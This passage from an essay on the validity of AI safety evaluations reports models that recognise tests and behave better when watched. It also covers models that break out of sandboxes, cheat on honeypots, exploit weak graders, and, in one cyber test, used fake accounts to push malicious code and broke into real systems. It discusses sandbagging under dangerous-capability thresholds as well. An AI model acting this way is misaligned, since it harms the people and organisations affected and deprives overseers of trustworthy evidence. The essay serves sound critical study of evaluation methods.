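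Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret for this reason. The company tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement could come from better training, better recognition of tests or both. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced less suspicion and had almost the same rate, 3.3%, which favours training as the explanation, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

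A small experiment shows how to separate the explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave a honeypot task to Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

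Fable 5.2 also looked much more honest than Opus 5.5 on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with 30% for Opus 5.5. But it still exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding task, and peralice concluded that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the added sentence changed nothing except the information the model had about the test.

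AISI and Anthropic have had the same disagreement about a real incident. In a cybersecurity test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

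A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which an evaluation told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

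### How people fake psychological tests

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for most of a century. A job applicant who reads the statement "I always finish what I start" can easily guess which answer an employer would like. In a 1999 review of experiments, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones found that people told to make a good impression typically raised their personality scores by about half a standard deviation or more. Test makers try to detect this with lie scales, which ask about small faults that nearly everyone has. Someone who claims never to get angry, for example, has probably made other answers look better too. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire from the 1940s, includes a lie scale.

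People also fake low scores, for example to win compensation for a head injury. On a memory test of 50 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing should guess about 25 correctly, and would get 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. A score of 10 therefore suggests the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

The equivalent worry in AI is that a model might hide a dangerous ability. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* notes that tests of dangerous abilities trigger safety measures when a model crosses a threshold, and asks what happens if models underperform on purpose. The psychologists' check would catch only a clumsy attempt. If the threshold is 50%, a model that could score 70% might deliberately score 40% without arousing suspicion.

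AI evaluators have some advantages. They can run the same model thousands of times, changing one sentence each time, and the model has no memory of earlier runs. They can also often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which no employer can do with an applicant. But this second advantage may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

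Experts disagree about how much honeypot evidence is worth. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists this as one of the main disagreements among 25 experts interviewed for an earlier AISI report. The disagreement matters for the predictions because public demonstrations helped to change other fields. Eklund's team knew in advance that their brain scans contained no real effect, but evaluators rarely know whether a model is safe before they test it. Evaluators can train a model to misbehave and see whether the tests catch it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

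### Tests that last for months

The publishers of the MMPI first revised it substantially in 1989, more than 40 years after its release, but SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI told others to stop using it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated, meaning models score so well that the tests reveal little about further progress.

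This rapid turnover makes some repairs easier, because researchers using a two-year-old benchmark don't have twenty years of results to defend. But it leaves little time to study construct validity. Suppose researchers spend a year testing whether a benchmark predicts how well models do in real jobs. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimates, those horizons will grow about tenfold before the study ends, and its results will describe models that few people still use.

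A change of method is harder to interpret in AI evaluation than in other fields, because AI developers would have to replace saturated benchmarks even if nobody had criticized them. A psychology journal that changed its standard analysis every year, by contrast, would clearly be responding to something. A new benchmark can also repeat the old design, as SWE-Bench Pro largely did, and still look like a response to the critics.

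### Who relies on the results?

Developers use evaluations to apply their own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic publishes risk reports. People disagree about how firmly these policies bind a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange in which the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

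Evaluations can also stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A company that shelves a product over test results is treating the tests as more than publicity, whatever their flaws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluations a role in regulation. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the most serious risks of their most capable models, and to decide whether those risks are acceptable before putting a model on the market. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The code calls for valid evaluations but cannot supply a validated test of, say, whether a model would deceive its developers.

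The companies that rely on AI evaluation results usually produce them. Banks also calculate their own value at risk, but supervisors can compare those figures with actual losses, which they can't do with estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

AI evaluation has outside testers, but they have little power. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute (AISI) independently tests leading systems before and after deployment. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Outside users forced change in forensic science when they could reject a result or reopen a case, whereas AISI can publish a worrying finding but the developer decides what to do about it.

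### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such a decision can rest on. It argues in eight main claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is low. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments and says that each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

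These four moderate arguments are probably not independent, so they may not add up to a strong one. For example, the good record of earlier models is reassuring only if someone would have noticed bad behaviour in them, and the same doubt applies to the tests of the new models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR's reviewers were not convinced by much of this argument but thought the conclusion was probably right. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.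 Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is serious because passing tests that miss most misaligned models is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, passing them lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, passing lowers it to about 8%.

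METR's conclusion therefore depends mostly on what the models could not do, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

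Outsiders can't fully check these judgments. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

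*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to dispute. But METR's review said that Anthropic's report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, which a reviewer who only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to write. The review is therefore evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic even without the power to make it change.

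### Can real results replace benchmarks?

Some of these problems disappear when people can directly check what an AI system produces. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later, the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

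None of the main complaints about benchmarks applies here. The models can't have memorized the proof, because nobody had found one. The formatting of the answer doesn't affect the checker's result. We can accept that the models proved the conjecture without a theory of mathematical ability, and the proof is valid whether or not they identified the task as a possible test. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem, but that is much less work than validating a benchmark.

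This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses AI progress because benchmarks are flawed, but it has limits even for claims about capability. A company may publish the proofs its models find and not mention the problems on which they failed, so readers can't tell from the successes how often a model succeeds or at what cost. A proof in analysis is also weak evidence that the same model can run a sales department.

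Claims about safety are harder to support than claims about capability, because one success proves that a model can do something, while no number of harmless runs proves that it will never do harm. If Mythos 5 had behaved well in all 43 of AISI's runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still have been as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million tasks a day. These limits hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

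Real outcomes can show that a safety claim is false, as the nine bad runs did. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and after the earlier incidents Anthropic widened its search for similar cases from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. These responses resemble the FBI's review of hair comparisons after DNA tests had cleared prisoners. But for the worst harms, waiting for an outcome defeats the purpose of testing. Results such as proofs can also make the safety case harder to make. METR thought the risk was low mainly because of what the models couldn't do, and any new ability that a misaligned model could use weakens that argument.
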